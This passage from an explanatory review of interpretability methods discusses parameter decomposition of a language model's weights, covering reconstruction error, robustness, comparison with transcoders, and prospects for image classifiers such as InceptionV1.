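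The next table shows how well the model works with different sets of subcomponents. The last column gives the fraction of its original training that the model had completed when it had the same error.

| Subcomponents used | Error on new text | Equivalent share of training |
|---|---|---|
| Original weights | 2.71 | 100% |
| All subcomponents | 2.72 | 82.4% |
| Unimportant ones weakened at random | 2.84 | 26.9% |
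| Only those with importance above 0 | 2.94 | 11.8% |
| Only those with importance above 0.5 | 3.02 | 8.0% |

Together, the subcomponents reproduce the model well. But if only the supposedly necessary ones remain, the model performs only as well as it did after about a tenth of its training, so the others still contribute. The decomposition also breaks under a longer search for damaging combinations. Its predictions diverge from the original model's by 0.8 after 20 steps of search and by 25 after 160. Bushnaq and colleagues argue that complete resistance to such a search isn't necessarily desirable.

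Many subcomponents respond to recognisable kinds of text. Those in the attention layers typically spread over several heads, so the groups that the method finds do not match the built-in heads. As a proof of concept, Bushnaq and colleagues used the subcomponents to edit the weights by hand, which changed how the model predicts emotions as they had anticipated.

The decomposition also reproduced the model better than transcoders did with the same number of active items. That advantage disappeared when both methods had the same training objective, but the transcoders did worse than the decomposition when the test differed from their training.

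Each subcomponent connects only one pattern over a layer's inputs to one pattern over its outputs, so a family of features such as the colour detectors would probably need many of them. Bushnaq and colleagues have a method for clustering subcomponents into larger components, which looks for a short description of which ones the model uses together. They rarely used it because most subcomponents were interpretable on their own, so it is unclear whether the larger components would correspond to families.

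Of the approaches in this section, parameter decomposition offers the best reason to think that the groups it finds are the network's own, because it doesn't change the network and so can't add structure to it. But the same weights can be written as a sum in many ways, and the penalties determine which one the method finds. Bushnaq and colleagues say they aren't confident that their measure of simplicity is the best choice. A grouping is more likely to belong to the network if it persists under reasonable changes to the penalties and the number of subcomponents.

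Bushnaq and colleagues also say the method is easy to apply to any architecture, but how well it works on image classifiers is an open question. InceptionV1 has fewer than 10 million weights, so size shouldn't be an obstacle. The 64-by-64 matrix between its first two layers is smaller than any matrix in the language model, and the colour axis is a known result to compare with.
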